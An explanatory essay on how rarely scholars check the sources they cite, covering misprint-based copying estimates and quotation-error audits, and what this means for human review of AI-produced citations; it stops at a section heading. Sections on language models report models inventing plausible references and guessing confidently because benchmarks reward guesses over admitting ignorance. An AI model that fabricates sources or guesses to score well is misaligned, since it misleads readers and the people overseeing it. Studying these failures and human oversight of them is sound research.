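# How often human experts check the sources they cite, and what this implies for human oversight of AI

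## What checking a source involves and who is expected to do it

A citation points from a statement in one work to another work that backs it up. In most scholarly writing it has two parts: a mark in the text (a number, or a name and a year) and an entry in the reference list, which gives the authors, title, journal, year, volume and pages so that a reader can find the work. Baethge and Jergas (2025) explain in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* that scholars cite to support what they assert, to send readers to earlier research and to credit the people who did it. The best-known measures of academic success, such as the h-index, are based on citation counts.

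An author who cites a source for a claim vouches, usually implicitly, that the source exists and that it supports the claim. Readers mostly take this on trust because nobody can check every source behind every paper, and much of the point of citing is to spare them that work.

Researchers who study science have long asked how far authors earn the trust that readers place in their citations. The question became more pressing when large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained to predict text, began to supply references, some of them to works that do not exist. Journals and regulators have largely responded by requiring a person to check what the LLM produces. Scholars' record of checking references, which long predates LLMs, is some of the best evidence available on what such a rule achieves.

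### Two checks at very different prices

Every detail in this example is made up. In 2009 Okafor and Lindqvist published "Evening coffee and sleep in hospital nurses" in the *Journal of Shift Medicine*, volume 14, pages 201–209. They reported that nurses who drank coffee after six in the evening took eleven minutes longer to fall asleep. A later author writing about hospital rotas cites the paper.

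An existence check confirms that the cited work exists and has the stated title and authors. The checker searches for the title in an index such as PubMed, the main database of medical papers, and compares the result with the citation. This is free, requires no knowledge of the subject, and takes about a minute if the index covers the journal. Software can do much of it. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) automatically checked thousands of references against two public databases.

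A support check means reading the cited work to confirm that it backs the claim attached to it. The checker needs the full text, which may be behind a paywall, and has to find the relevant passage. Judging whether the passage supports the claim then takes some expertise. For example, the checker may have to decide whether a delay of eleven minutes among nurses supports a sentence about shift workers in general. Checking a paper with fifty references this way takes days.

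Reading only the abstract is a poor substitute for reading the full paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many medical journals follow, warns in its *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025) that abstracts often differ from the main text.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats whether a cited work exists as a more basic question than whether it supports the claim. This is logically correct, because a checker cannot read a work that does not exist. Confirming that the work exists, however, does not show whether it supports the claim.

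### How a reference goes wrong

A *reference error* is a mistake in the bibliographic details of a cited work. For example, the rota paper cites volume 41 of a journal instead of volume 14. A reader loses a few minutes finding the source, but the error doesn't affect the claim about coffee.

A *quotation error* is a citation whose source exists but does not say what the citing author claims. The term comes from research on medical publishing and covers paraphrases as well as direct quotations. If the rota paper wrongly gives the delay as twelve minutes, the error is minor. If it cites Okafor and Lindqvist for the claim that evening coffee makes nurses give patients the wrong drugs, which they never studied, the error is *major*, meaning that the source does not support the claim at all. Baethge and Jergas repeat real examples of both from an early audit by de Lacey and colleagues. One article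 referred to 42 patients where its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Another stated that immediate memory span stays intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that did not mention the disorder.

A *secondary citation* involves a third work that comes between the citing paper and the original source. Suppose that a 2015 review by Brandt repeats the eleven-minute figure. The rota author may cite Brandt for it, which sends readers to a review that doesn't contain the evidence and credits Brandt with other people's data. Or the author may read only Brandt but cite Okafor and Lindqvist, which looks better but hides from readers that the author never saw the original. ICMJE asks authors to cite original research whenever possible, because reviews do not always reflect it accurately.

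The related term *copied citation* refers to an entry that an author takes from another paper's reference list rather than from the cited work. If Brandt's list has "volume 41", the copy will have it too. Copying an entry does not prove that the author left the cited work unread, because someone may read Okafor and Lindqvist carefully and still copy the entry from Brandt to save typing.

A *fabricated reference* points to a work that does not exist, whether a person or an AI system invented it. In the example, it might be Okafor and Brandt (2012), "Evening coffee and medication errors in night nurses", *Journal of Shift Medicine*, volume 17, pages 88–96. Both researchers and the journal are real in the story, but the article is not, although it is exactly what the rota author needed.

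The boundary of this last category is unclear. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an examination of references in computing-education research, describes an entry with the title and venue of a real conference paper on training for schoolteachers. The four listed authors are all prominent in the field, but none of them wrote the paper, and no paper in the proceedings starts on the page given. *Testing Our Foundations* classes the entry as hallucinated, the usual word for content that an AI system has made up. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, matches references to real papers mainly by title and would count the same entry as a real paper with some false details. Counts of fabricated references therefore depend partly on how such entries are classified.

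An *unmatched reference* is one that an automated search cannot link to any known work. The number of such references depends on the database searched. Some are fabricated, but others are genuine works that the database does not yet cover, or entries that the software misread, so a fair count needs a person or a second search to sort them.

### Who is asked to look

Authors are formally responsible for both checks. ICMJE holds them responsible for citing accurately and says they "should be able to attest that the references cited support the associated statement". It accepts verification of bibliographic details against either PubMed or the original, so an author can do that part without opening the paper. The European Association of Science Editors recommends in its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024) that journals remind authors and reviewers always to read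 and verify what they cite.

Co-authors approve the final version and agree to answer for the accuracy of the whole paper. ICMJE also expects them to know who did which part and to have confidence in one another's contributions. For references, this means trusting whoever wrote the paragraph, since no rule requires a second author to reread the first author's sources.

Next, peer reviewers, who are outside experts, assess the manuscript for the journal. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a charity that advises journals, sets out their duties in its *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017). Reviewers should read the manuscript and its supplementary files thoroughly, declare competing interests, support their criticisms with evidence and not demand citations to their own work. Neither this document nor ICMJE's shorter list of reviewers' duties tells them to check the author's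 references. Individual journals sometimes ask for more. For example, one journal's *Guidelines for Reviewers* asks whether the references are appropriate and up to date, but a reviewer can answer that by glancing down the list.

Under ICMJE's rules, the editor is ultimately responsible for selecting everything the journal prints, but the only material ICMJE tells editors to fact-check is journal commentary, such as news sections and social media posts.

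Readers of a published paper have no duty to check it or its sources, though ICMJE wants journals to give them a way to comment on published articles. A reader who later cites the paper takes on an author's duty to check it, but not the sources it cites.

So a bad reference gets past many people, but only the person who added it is clearly instructed to open the source. Everyone after that can reasonably assume the source has been checked. These rules are mostly medical, and they record what organisations ask for, which may differ from what people do.

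### Why a language model can cite nothing

An LLM generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from an enormous body of writing. It reproduces the format of a reference easily, because names, year, title, journal, volume and pages appear in the same few arrangements millions of times in that writing. The details are harder to get right. For example, no pattern predicts that a particular article begins on page 201, and the training text may contain that fact once or never.

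*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on how often a language model produces falsehoods. Any text generator can also be used to classify statements as true or false, by labelling as true whatever it gives a high probability. If it classifies some kinds of facts badly, it must also generate falsehoods about them. The proof shows that its error rate when generating is at least about twice its error rate when classifying, minus two corrections. These are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and when the model's probabilities are well calibrated. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so if a fifth of those in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The page numbers of a rarely cited article are much like birthdays in this respect.

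A model could in principle leave the gap blank, and developers do train their systems to admit ignorance. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests encourage guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing, so developers who tune their models to score well end up with models that guess.

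*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, reports a more specific mechanism inside the company's model Claude. Claude declines to answer by default, but internal signals for a familiar person or topic switch that default off. Sometimes this happens when Claude recognizes a name but has nothing else stored about the person, and it then fills in a plausible answer. A request for a paper by a well-known researcher can easily cause this error.

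Niimi gives an example of a fabricated citation. When asked for papers on a method of ranking customers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned an article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a marketing journal, volume, issue and page numbers. The article does not exist, but some of the authors' names, the opening of the title and the journal come from different real publications. Niimi argues that a model can reproduce heavily cited works almost word for word, because their details recur throughout the training text, but blends the details of obscure works.

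Fabricated references look right because producing plausible text is what language models learned best. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes them as correctly formatted, suited to their context and nearly impossible to tell from genuine ones without independent verification. A confident tone is not evidence that a reference is real either. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) observes that a model working from memory alone cannot separate confident recall from confident invention. Someone therefore has to search for the cited work to confirm that it exists, however carefully they have read the entry.

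Many current AI systems search the web before they answer, and they invent less when they work from retrieved documents. Retrieval does much less to ensure that a cited source supports the claim, since a system can still link to a real paper and misstate its contents.

### The assumption under test

A *human in the loop* arrangement requires a person to review or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. Scholarly publishing has adopted a version of this. In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) added a section to its rules, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which makes humans "ultimately responsible for reviewing and ensuring the accuracy" of AI-assisted content. Some laws also require human oversight of AI. Such a rule establishes who is to blame for errors, but it protects readers only if the responsible person notices fabricated output. That is an empirical assumption,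 and one reason to doubt it is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking.

Citations are an unusually good place to test the assumption because a cited work either exists or does not, and the record is public, so anyone can repeat the check years later. Few other kinds of AI output can be checked this way. Specialists may argue for a long time over whether a summary is fair or a diagnosis is sound. The people checking citations are experts who sign their names to the work and have something to lose. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) argues that inserting unverified references to non-existent works is indistinguishable from falsification, which the main professional societies in engineering and computing treat as misconduct. Scholars were also making errors in references well before LLMs existed, which provides a baseline.

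Someone who misses a fake citation that a one-minute search would expose is unlikely to do better when a check takes an afternoon. But many researchers regard the reference list as clerical work, and might check a drug dose much more carefully. Findings about citations apply best to routine review, where the reviewer expects to find nothing wrong.

Almost nobody has directly observed whether experts open the sources they cite, so the evidence consists of self-reports and traces such as quotation errors. Surveys record what people say they do, which may differ from what they do. Audits that compare claims with their sources reveal quotation errors, but these don't show whether the author skipped the paper or misread it.

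Researchers also cannot calculate the *catch rate*, the share of existing errors that a checker or a whole review process finds and removes, from published papers alone. If manuscripts arrive with *N* errors and *S* of them survive into print, the catch rate is (*N* − *S*)/*N*, but the published record supplies only *S*. If three fabricated references appear in print, the catch rate could be 97 per cent if a hundred were submitted, or zero if only those three were. To learn *N*, researchers have to plant errors themselves or obtain the manuscripts as they stood before review.

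Researchers can study authors' own conduct through misprints in citations. When many papers give the same wrong page number for the same work, their authors probably copied the error rather than making it independently. Researchers can use these repeated errors to estimate the *consultation rate*, *R*, which is the probability that an author who finds a reference in another paper takes its details from the original work. *R* doesn't measure whether the author read the work, since an author can consult the title page and read no further.

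## Estimating from repeated misprints how many citations are copied

Kaplan asked in 1965 how often scholars copy references from someone else's bibliography, as Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens recall in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025). Scholars' own answers are unreliable. Psychologists sometimes include test questions that only a liar could answer favourably, and Simkin and Roychowdhury, electrical engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, suggest in *Read before you cite!* (2003) that the ideal one for scientists would be "Do you read all of the papers that you cite?" Instead of asking scientists, they used misprints to estimate how many citations are copied.

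### A simple ratio

In late 2002, the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI) ran the main citation database, the forerunner of today's Web of Science. The database held 4,301 citations to a 1973 paper by the physicists J. M. Kosterlitz and D. J. Thouless. The volume, page or year was wrong in 196 of them. These 196 citations contained only 45 different mistakes, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

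If repeated misprints are copies, 151 of the 196 faulty citations come from earlier reference lists. Simkin and Roychowdhury give the other 45 the benefit of the doubt and assume that their authors worked from the original. Writing *D* for the number of distinct misprints and *T* for the total, they get a first estimate of the consultation rate:

*R* ≈ *D*/*T* = 45/196 = 0.23

This estimate doesn't account for the possibility that the 45 people who made the original slips may have made them while copying too. If copiers and non-copiers are equally prone to slips, only a fraction *R* of those 45 worked from the original paper, and the share of non-copiers among the 196 falls to about 5 per cent.

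Simkin and Roychowdhury explain in *An introduction to the theory of citing* (2006) why the estimate holds even though misprinted citations are an unrepresentative sample, with a larger share of copies than citations in general. Misprints still give a reliable measure of how often people copy an entry. The average misprint in the Kosterlitz-Thouless data was copied (*T* − *D*)/*D*, or about 3.4, times. Someone copying an entry doesn't know whether it is right, so a correct entry should be copied as often as a misprinted one. Each entry that an author took from the original therefore has about 3.4 copies descending from it. This means about one citation in 4.4 was taken from the original, which matches the earlier estimate of 0.23.

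### How misprints multiply

In the full model, citers are added one at a time. Each finds the work through a randomly chosen paper that already cites it, or occasionally through the original. With probability *R*, the citer takes the details from the original. Otherwise, the citer copies the existing entry, including any misprints. Either way, the citer makes a new misprint with probability *M*.

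A new citation can thus be wrong for two reasons. The citer may make a fresh slip, or may faithfully copy an entry that was already wrong. If *t* is the share of existing citations with a misprint, the second event has probability (1 − *R*)(1 − *M*)*t*. After many citations the share settles down, and new citations are wrong as often as old ones:

*t* = *M* + (1 − *R*)(1 − *M*)*t*

With *N* citations in all, *t* is *T*/*N*. Each distinct misprint began as one fresh slip, so *M* is *D*/*N*. Putting these in and solving for *R* gives the corrected formula:

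*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*)

For the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper, this is 45/196 × 4,105/4,256, or 0.22. The correction is small because fewer than one citation in twenty contains a misprint.

The model also predicts how common individual misprints become. A misprint that already appears in fifty reference lists is fifty times as likely to be copied next as a misprint that appears in one. This produces a power law, in which the number of misprints that occur exactly *K* times falls off roughly as 1/*K*^γ, where γ = 1 + 1/[(1 − *R*)(1 − *M*)]. With *R* at 0.2 and *M* at 0.01, γ is about 2.3. The observed value for the Kosterlitz-Thouless paper is close to 2. The power law supports the general picture of copying, but it doesn't help to estimate *R*, because the exponent barely changes when *R* is small, and for some of the papers that Simkin and Roychowdhury later examined,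 the fitted curve implies a negative *R*, which is impossible.

No real paper starts in the settled state. The first citers have few misprints to copy, so errors accumulate more slowly than the formula assumes, and a given number of repeats implies more copying. Allowing for this lowers the Kosterlitz-Thouless estimate from 0.22 to 0.17. The same effect keeps the simple ratio *D*/*T* above zero even if no citer looked at the original. When *R* is close to zero, *T*/*D* approaches the natural logarithm of *N*, which is about 8.4 for 4,301 citations, so *D*/*T* would still be about 0.12.

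### Twelve papers

Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* (2005), extended the count to twelve celebrated physics papers. Five of them show the range:

| Cited paper | Citations (*N*) | Misprints (*T*) | Distinct (*D*) | *D*/*T* | Corrected formula | Simulation median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson 1974 | 2,578 | 263 | 32 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Kosterlitz and Thouless 1973 | 4,301 | 196 | 45 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
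| Bak and Tang 1989 | 397 | 61 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld 1987 | 1,717 | 33 | 14 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Feigenbaum 1978 | 1,639 | 36 | 21 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

Across all twelve papers, the corrected formula gives values of *R* from 0.11 to 0.58. In their simulations, Simkin and Roychowdhury scattered each paper's distinct misprints at random through its sequence of citations, let simulated citers copy from one another, and recorded how often each value of *R* reproduced the observed total number of misprints. The median estimates for individual papers run from 0.10 to 0.49. When they assumed a single *R* for all twelve papers and combined the evidence, the median was 0.18, with a 95 per cent probability that *R* is below 0.34.

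A single value can be compatible with separate estimates that differ fivefold, because chance strongly affects how often a misprint is copied. A misprint that appears early can be copied many times, while an identical one made later may not spread. Wilson's 1974 paper has more misprints than the settling-down equation allows at any value of *R*, yet almost 5 per cent of simulated runs at *R* = 0.2 produced at least as many. A statistical test found the twelve totals entirely consistent with a common value of 0.2. However, twelve papers are too few for that test to detect moderate differences, and the 34 per cent bound accounts only for chance variation within the model, not for the possibility that the model is wrong.

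The sample is also narrow. All twelve papers appeared between 1969 and 1989 and have Wilson, Kosterlitz, Feigenbaum or Bak among their authors. Simkin and Roychowdhury had to choose famous papers because others attract too few misprints to analyse. *A mathematical theory of citing* gives *R* = 0.2 ± 0.1, and subtracting this from 1 produces their best-known claim, that authors copy 70–90 per cent of scientific citations from other reference lists. That claim generalises from famous physics papers to science as a whole.

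### Why *R* is not the share of citers who read the paper

The press took the claim further. New Scientist's *Scientists exposed as sloppy reporters* said that many who cited the paper correctly "were simply lucky". People still equate copying a citation with not reading the source. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes a tool for checking manuscripts, states that authors copy 70–90 per cent of citations "without reading the original". It cites the 2003 report, although the range comes from the twelve-paper study.

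Simkin and Roychowdhury are partly to blame, since they call anyone who copies a citation a "non-reader". But they also define "reader" broadly, to include anyone who at least consulted a trusted source for the citation's details, such as a heavily used database. Someone who looked the paper up in a database and never opened it therefore counts as a reader.

*R* also leaves out citers who come to the work directly. In the model, a citer who arrives when there are *n* places to find the work, counting the original, has a 1/*n* chance of landing on the original. That makes almost no difference for a paper with thousands of citations and a large one for a paper with ten. The expected share of citers who consulted the original, whichever way they found it, is

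*R*\* = *R* + (1 − *R*) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*)/*N*

If *R* is 0.2, a paper with ten citations has an *R*\* of about 0.43, so roughly four of its ten citers consulted it. Most papers have few citations, which raises the average. Simkin and Roychowdhury applied the formula to every paper in a large set from the journal *Physical Review D*, weighted each paper by its citations, and got an average of 0.33. By this estimate, about a third of all citations come from someone who consulted the original, compared with a fifth for famous papers.

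The 1/*n* rule is a convenient modelling assumption that nobody has observed. Data from the same journal allow a rough check. Simkin and Roychowdhury had counted over 24,000 papers in the set in an earlier analysis. In *Theory of citing* (2011), they acknowledge that 5,735 of these were phantoms, which misprinted citations had created in the database. The phantoms had collected 17,382 citations, about three each. Dividing 5,735 by 17,382 again gives 0.33, this time from the journal's whole output and with no assumption about *R*. The agreement is encouraging, though any faults in the database affect this count as well.

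### Objections to the inference

The computer scientist Edward Felten made the most important objection in *Sloppy Science*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He pointed out that people also copy bibliography entries for papers they have read. He had often read a paper and later looked up its details elsewhere, and he assumed that some of his resulting entries contained other people's typing errors.

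Simkin and Roychowdhury had tried to answer this objection in their first report. They argued that before the internet, copying an entry from someone else's reference list took about as much effort as copying it from the original paper, so a person who had the original had little reason to use the list. They also argued that anyone who used a misprinted entry to find the paper would have gone to the wrong page and discovered the mistake.

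The second argument is a good reason to doubt that people tracked the paper down through the faulty entry, but it doesn't address Felten's case, in which they read the paper first. A physicist who had read Kosterlitz and Thouless years before, and was finishing a manuscript with a colleague's paper on the desk, had every reason to copy the citation from it. In their 2005 paper, Simkin and Roychowdhury appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler explanation, but concede that they cannot rigorously prove that copiers do not read. The principle doesn't help much here because both explanations are ordinary, so Felten's objection stands.

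Other critics objected to the count itself, because some slips are more likely than others and two authors might make the same one by chance. The 2003 report's answer to this is too hasty. It puts the chance of making the same single-digit error in a four-digit page number at one in ten thousand, but such a number has only 36 single-digit variants. The later paper's answer is more careful. About two-thirds of the distinct misprints involve one wrong digit, one missing or extra digit, or two neighbouring digits swapped, and a typical reference has over fifty possible slips of these kinds. If each had a one-in-fifty chance, the most common of the 196 Kosterlitz-Thouless misprints would have appeared about four times, but it appeared 78 times. Chance alone could explain that only if two in every five people who made any mistake had independently made this one.

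A fault in the database could better explain the repeated misprint. Stegmann (2002), in *Read before you cite!*, a message to a mailing list for citation researchers under the same title as the report, identified the popular misprint as page 118 instead of 1181. Stegmann looked up five of the papers that supposedly contained it. Two did, but the other three had cited the page correctly, and the database had introduced the error when it recorded their references. Stegmann concluded that the equations probably needed changing. This objection is serious because a systematic recording fault produces long runs of identical misprints, which look exactly like copied ones.

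Simkin and Roychowdhury responded by checking 88 supposedly misprinted citations against the printed articles. The misprint was really there in 72, but the other 16 (18 per cent) had the correct volume, page and year. They consider this level of noise acceptable. They also point out that a database sometimes silently corrects authors' mistakes, which hides an unknown number of real misprints. But an average of 18 per cent is reassuring only if the errors are spread evenly, and Stegmann's three out of five suggests that they may cluster in the misprint that matters most.

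Shared authorship is another source of repeats. Someone who reuses an old bibliography will repeat its misprints, and may well have read the original long ago. In the Kosterlitz-Thouless data, 39 of the repeats came from papers with an author in common. Leaving them out reduces *T* from 196 to 157 and raises the simple ratio from 0.23 to 0.29. Alternatively, counting the 11 repeats by a misprint's own originator as not copied gives 56/196, also 0.29.

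To combine these corrections, suppose that Stegmann's three in five holds for all 78 occurrences of the popular misprint, which would make 47 of them database errors, and that none of these overlap with the 39 repeats from shared authors. *T* then falls to 110, and *D*/*T* rises to 0.41. Even under assumptions this unfavourable to the method, most citers would still have copied. But the uncertainty about the data is at least as large as the statistical uncertainty described by the 34 per cent bound.

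### Other traces of copying

Simkin and Roychowdhury found two earlier studies that measured copying, with very different results. In 1983 Broadus examined 148 papers that cited both a renowned book and a work whose title the book had misquoted in its references. Of these papers, 34 (23 per cent) repeated the same wrong title. In 1995 Hoerman and Nowicke examined a passage from the philosopher Ortega that Cole and Cole had quoted with three distortions. Of the seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and also quoted the passage, six reproduced all three distortions.

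The two figures measure different things. Broadus could catch only people who copied the faulty title. He couldn't distinguish an author who copied a correct entry from some third paper from one who checked the source, so his 23 per cent is a minimum. Hoerman and Nowicke's 86 per cent agrees well with the misprint estimates, but it rests on seven papers whose authors all had a copy of the quotation in front of them. Their case is better evidence of whether authors read the source than any page number, because an author with Ortega's book open would have seen the right words and would probably not have made the same three changes independently.

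The largest follow-up concerns two laboratory methods papers, by Lowry and colleagues (1951) and by Laemmli (1970), which are the most cited papers in the world. Liang and Zhong (2023), in *Dissemination network of referencing errors*, searched Web of Science for citations with the wrong volume or first page. They were most interested in "double errors", with both numbers wrong, because independent authors are very unlikely to produce the same pair. They did not estimate *R*, but the ratio of distinct to total errors follows from their counts:

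| Error | Lowry: distinct / total | Ratio | Laemmli: distinct / total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page only | 249 / 901 | 0.28 | 49 / 8,764 | 0.006 |
| Volume only | 30 / 112 | 0.27 | 285 / 7,395 | 0.04 |
| Both | 370 / 665 | 0.56 | 225 / 463 | 0.49 |
| All | 649 / 1,678 | 0.39 | 559 / 16,622 | 0.03 |

If copiers treated every entry alike, as the model assumes, the ratio should be about the same in each row, but it varies. The overall figure for Laemmli is lower than the model normally allows even if nobody consulted the original. With some 224,000 citations, the average misprint should appear about 12 times at most, but it appears 30 times. The cause could be an early misprint that was widely copied or a fault in the database, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which. With this many citations, more authors will also make the same misprint by chance. Lowry's first page is 265,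 which has only 27 single-digit variants, so among 901 wrong page numbers, many authors must have made the same mistake independently.

Double errors largely avoid the problem of chance, and the ratio based on them is about 0.5 for both papers, well above 0.2. Biochemists may copy less than physicists, or many double errors may be one-off accidents in recording, which would inflate the number of distinct errors. Either way, the best later data confirm that copying is common, but not that four citers in five do it.

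To trace how the errors spread, Liang and Zhong also mapped which of the faulty papers cited one another and which shared authors, for the ten most frequent double errors in citations to Lowry. In eight of the ten groups, some papers cited others with the same mistake, as one would expect if authors copied from papers they were using. In another group, no paper cited any other and there was no common author, so Liang and Zhong infer that people copied the entry from a paper they did not cite. The remaining group consists of thirteen papers, published between 1999 and 2007, that share an author and all give page 6300 of volume 261.

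Some authors copy more than the reference entry. *Citation sentence reuse behavior of scientists* (2017) compared the sentences computer scientists use to describe the work they cite, and found about 26,000 articles with at least one such sentence identical to one in another paper. Felten's defence is weaker here. It is normal to look up a forgotten page number, but an author who has read a paper should be able to say what is in it.

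### Estimates from the pattern of citations

Physicists have also estimated how many references an author could have found in the reference lists of other papers that the author cites. Clough, Gollings and colleagues (2013), in *Transitive reduction of citation networks*, took 27,383 papers on theoretical high-energy physics and deleted every citation whose target could also be reached through a chain of other citations. For example, if paper A cites B and C, and B also cites C, the citation from A to C is deleted, because A's author could have copied it from B. This removed about 80 per cent of the citations, and one paper's count fell from 1,641 to three.

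Clough and colleagues regard the match with Simkin and Roychowdhury's 78 per cent as strong evidence that the surviving citations are mostly to work the citing authors had read, though they accept that they also deleted an unknown number of honest citations. The match is probably a coincidence, because the procedure identifies citations that an author could have copied, and anyone who reads a field thoroughly will cite both a recent paper and the older ones it builds on. The procedure also removes 73 per cent of citations between judgments of the US Supreme Court, where judges may cite several precedents for the same point to show how well supported it is.

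Goldberg, Anthony and Evans (2014), in *Modelling Citation Networks*, reached a similar figure by simulating how authors search. Their model best fits the citation counts of the same body of physics papers when authors find about 80 per cent of references through the reference lists of papers they already have. Golosovsky and Solomon (2014), in *Uncovering the dynamics of citations of scientific papers*, estimated that share at about 65 per cent for physics, with authors finding the other 35 per cent directly in journals or databases.

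These percentages are best treated as rough upper limits on copying. If authors find 35 per cent of references directly, they can have copied no more than about 65 per cent from the lists where they found them. That is just below Simkin and Roychowdhury's 70–90 per cent, and very close to the 67 per cent implied by their figure of 0.33 for the literature as a whole. How far the true share falls below the limit depends on whether authors read the references they find in other people's lists, which Golosovsky and Solomon simply assume they do.

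Citation counts cannot show whether scientists read the papers they cite. Only the misprints bear on that, and only indirectly. Simkin and Roychowdhury have a second model in which a scientist picks a few random papers, cites them and copies some of their references. It reproduces the spread of citations in *Physical Review D* well, including the 44 papers out of some 18,500 that had at least 500 citations each. They offer this as a sign that copying can make a paper famous regardless of merit. But Golosovsky and Solomon's model, in which scientists read diligently, fits the counts for physics papers too. In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury acknowledge that a later version of their own model does not require the copied papers to go unread.

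*How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?*, a 2003 newsletter item from the US Office of Research Integrity, mentions a physicist with experience of citation statistics who did not accept the low figure and thought that about half of citers read the original. This was one person's judgement, but the double errors in citations to Lowry and Laemmli point to a similar number.

Authors' own accounts are even more favorable. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 authors how well they knew particular references in their papers. The average was 3.07 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant knowing all the findings, data and methods and some of the limitations. This doesn't contradict a low *R*, because the scale had no option for someone who had never opened the paper. The lowest option was knowing only the main findings, which an author can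 learn from an abstract or someone else's summary. But the survey raises a doubt about extending *R* to ordinary papers. The same author tended to know highly cited works slightly better than lightly cited ones, whereas the formula for *R*\* implies that people consult obscure papers more often.

### Reference software and the future of the method

Most of the citations behind these estimates date from before authors could import a reference with a click. Authors can now use a reference manager, a program that stores and formats references, to fetch a complete record from a publisher or database. Often they need only the DOI, a permanent code that identifies a publication. Nobody appears to have repeated the full misprint calculation for papers written this way.

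Copying and pasting alone would not invalidate the method. Simkin and Roychowdhury considered a variant of their model in which copiers reproduce entries perfectly and only people working from the original make new misprints, and in that case the simple ratio *D*/*T* is exact. Importing records is more of a problem, because an author who has never seen the paper can now produce a correct entry. Misprints become rarer, and correct details are weaker evidence of the author's diligence. The first report's generous definition of a reader even includes such an author. *R* measured today might well be higher than 0.2 even if authors read no more than before.

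Misprints can now also spread through imported records. When a database holds a faulty record, everyone who downloads it can publish the same mistake without copying from another paper's reference list. Pasting in ready-made entries is familiar enough that *GhostCite* (2026), a large study of whether citations are valid, included a survey question on copying BibTeX entries (a common text format for references) from the internet without checking them.

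Liang and Zhong's data suggest that software has reduced misprints but not eliminated them. Most of the double errors date from the 1980s and 1990s, but one of the frequent ones appeared as late as 2017. These are raw counts, so part of the decline may be due to changes in how often people cited the two papers.

Fabricated references may be better markers of copying than misprints. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of references in survey papers about AI, points out that references assembled from parts of real ones have distinctive combinations of title, authors and identifier, which would make copies easy to trace. It is not yet known whether later authors copy them. Such a marker would also answer Felten's objection, because nobody can have read a work that does not exist.

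According to *sciwrite-lint*, the *GhostCite* study found the same fabricated citation in 16 papers. If 16 papers shared a misprinted page number, that would be good evidence of copying. But a language model may give the same invented reference to many people who ask it similar questions, even if they have not seen one another's papers. To tell whether the citation was copied or generated repeatedly, researchers would have to trace which of the 16 papers cite one another, as Liang and Zhong did for misprints.

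## How often cited sources fail to support the claim

Since the 1980s, researchers have compared tens of thousands of citations with their sources, mostly in medical journals, and on average about one claim in six doesn't match its source. These checks are a more direct test of whether authors know what the cited works contain than repeated misprints, which show only that authors copy references.

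### How an audit works

A typical audit covers one specialty, because the auditors have to understand the papers. They pick a few journals, draw a random sample of a hundred or more references from recent articles, and obtain the full text of each source. They then find the sentences in the citing article that rely on the source and decide whether it supports them. Ideally, two people do this independently and settle disagreements by discussion. But *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reviewed 28 audits and found that only 15 had at least two independent raters.

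They describe the 1985 audit by de Lacey and colleagues as probably the first. It found errors in 15 per cent of 300 citations and graded them as minor or major, a division that became standard. An error was minor if it might mislead a reader but did not fundamentally change the source's meaning, as with the miscounted abscess patients. The claim about Korsakoff's syndrome was a major error.

*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) collects examples of citation errors from several audits, and some are harder to grade than others. One article cited a paper by Lowe as evidence that alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, but the paper was about treatment and did not cover causes, so this is plainly a major error. Another article reported that vitamin A levels in the blood had no association with later cancer, when the source had found this only for breast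 cancer. The auditors called this error minor, though a reader interested in lung cancer might consider it major.

Since grading takes judgement, auditors measure how well the raters agree. The raw percentage is misleading because most citations are right. Two raters who each marked 17 per cent of claims as wrong at random, without reading anything, would still agree on 72 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

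κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between raters. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Baethge and Jergas received kappa values from seven audits for their 2025 review, and the average was 0.73. With 17 per cent of claims marked wrong, that means raters agreed on about 92 per cent of claims. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports similar values, 0.63 and 0.76, for two annotators who sorted citations into finer types of error to test detection software.

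Agreement is much worse for minor errors. The only audit in the 2015 review that separated major from minor errors had a kappa of just 0.26 for minor ones. Counts of major errors are therefore more trustworthy than totals.

The auditors seem to have been lenient. In an earlier audit of their own, for example, Jergas and Baethge accepted sources for sentences like "psychiatrists have long debated X" that were merely examples of the debate. Strictly, such a sentence needs a source showing that the debate has been long.

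### Forty-six audits of medical writing

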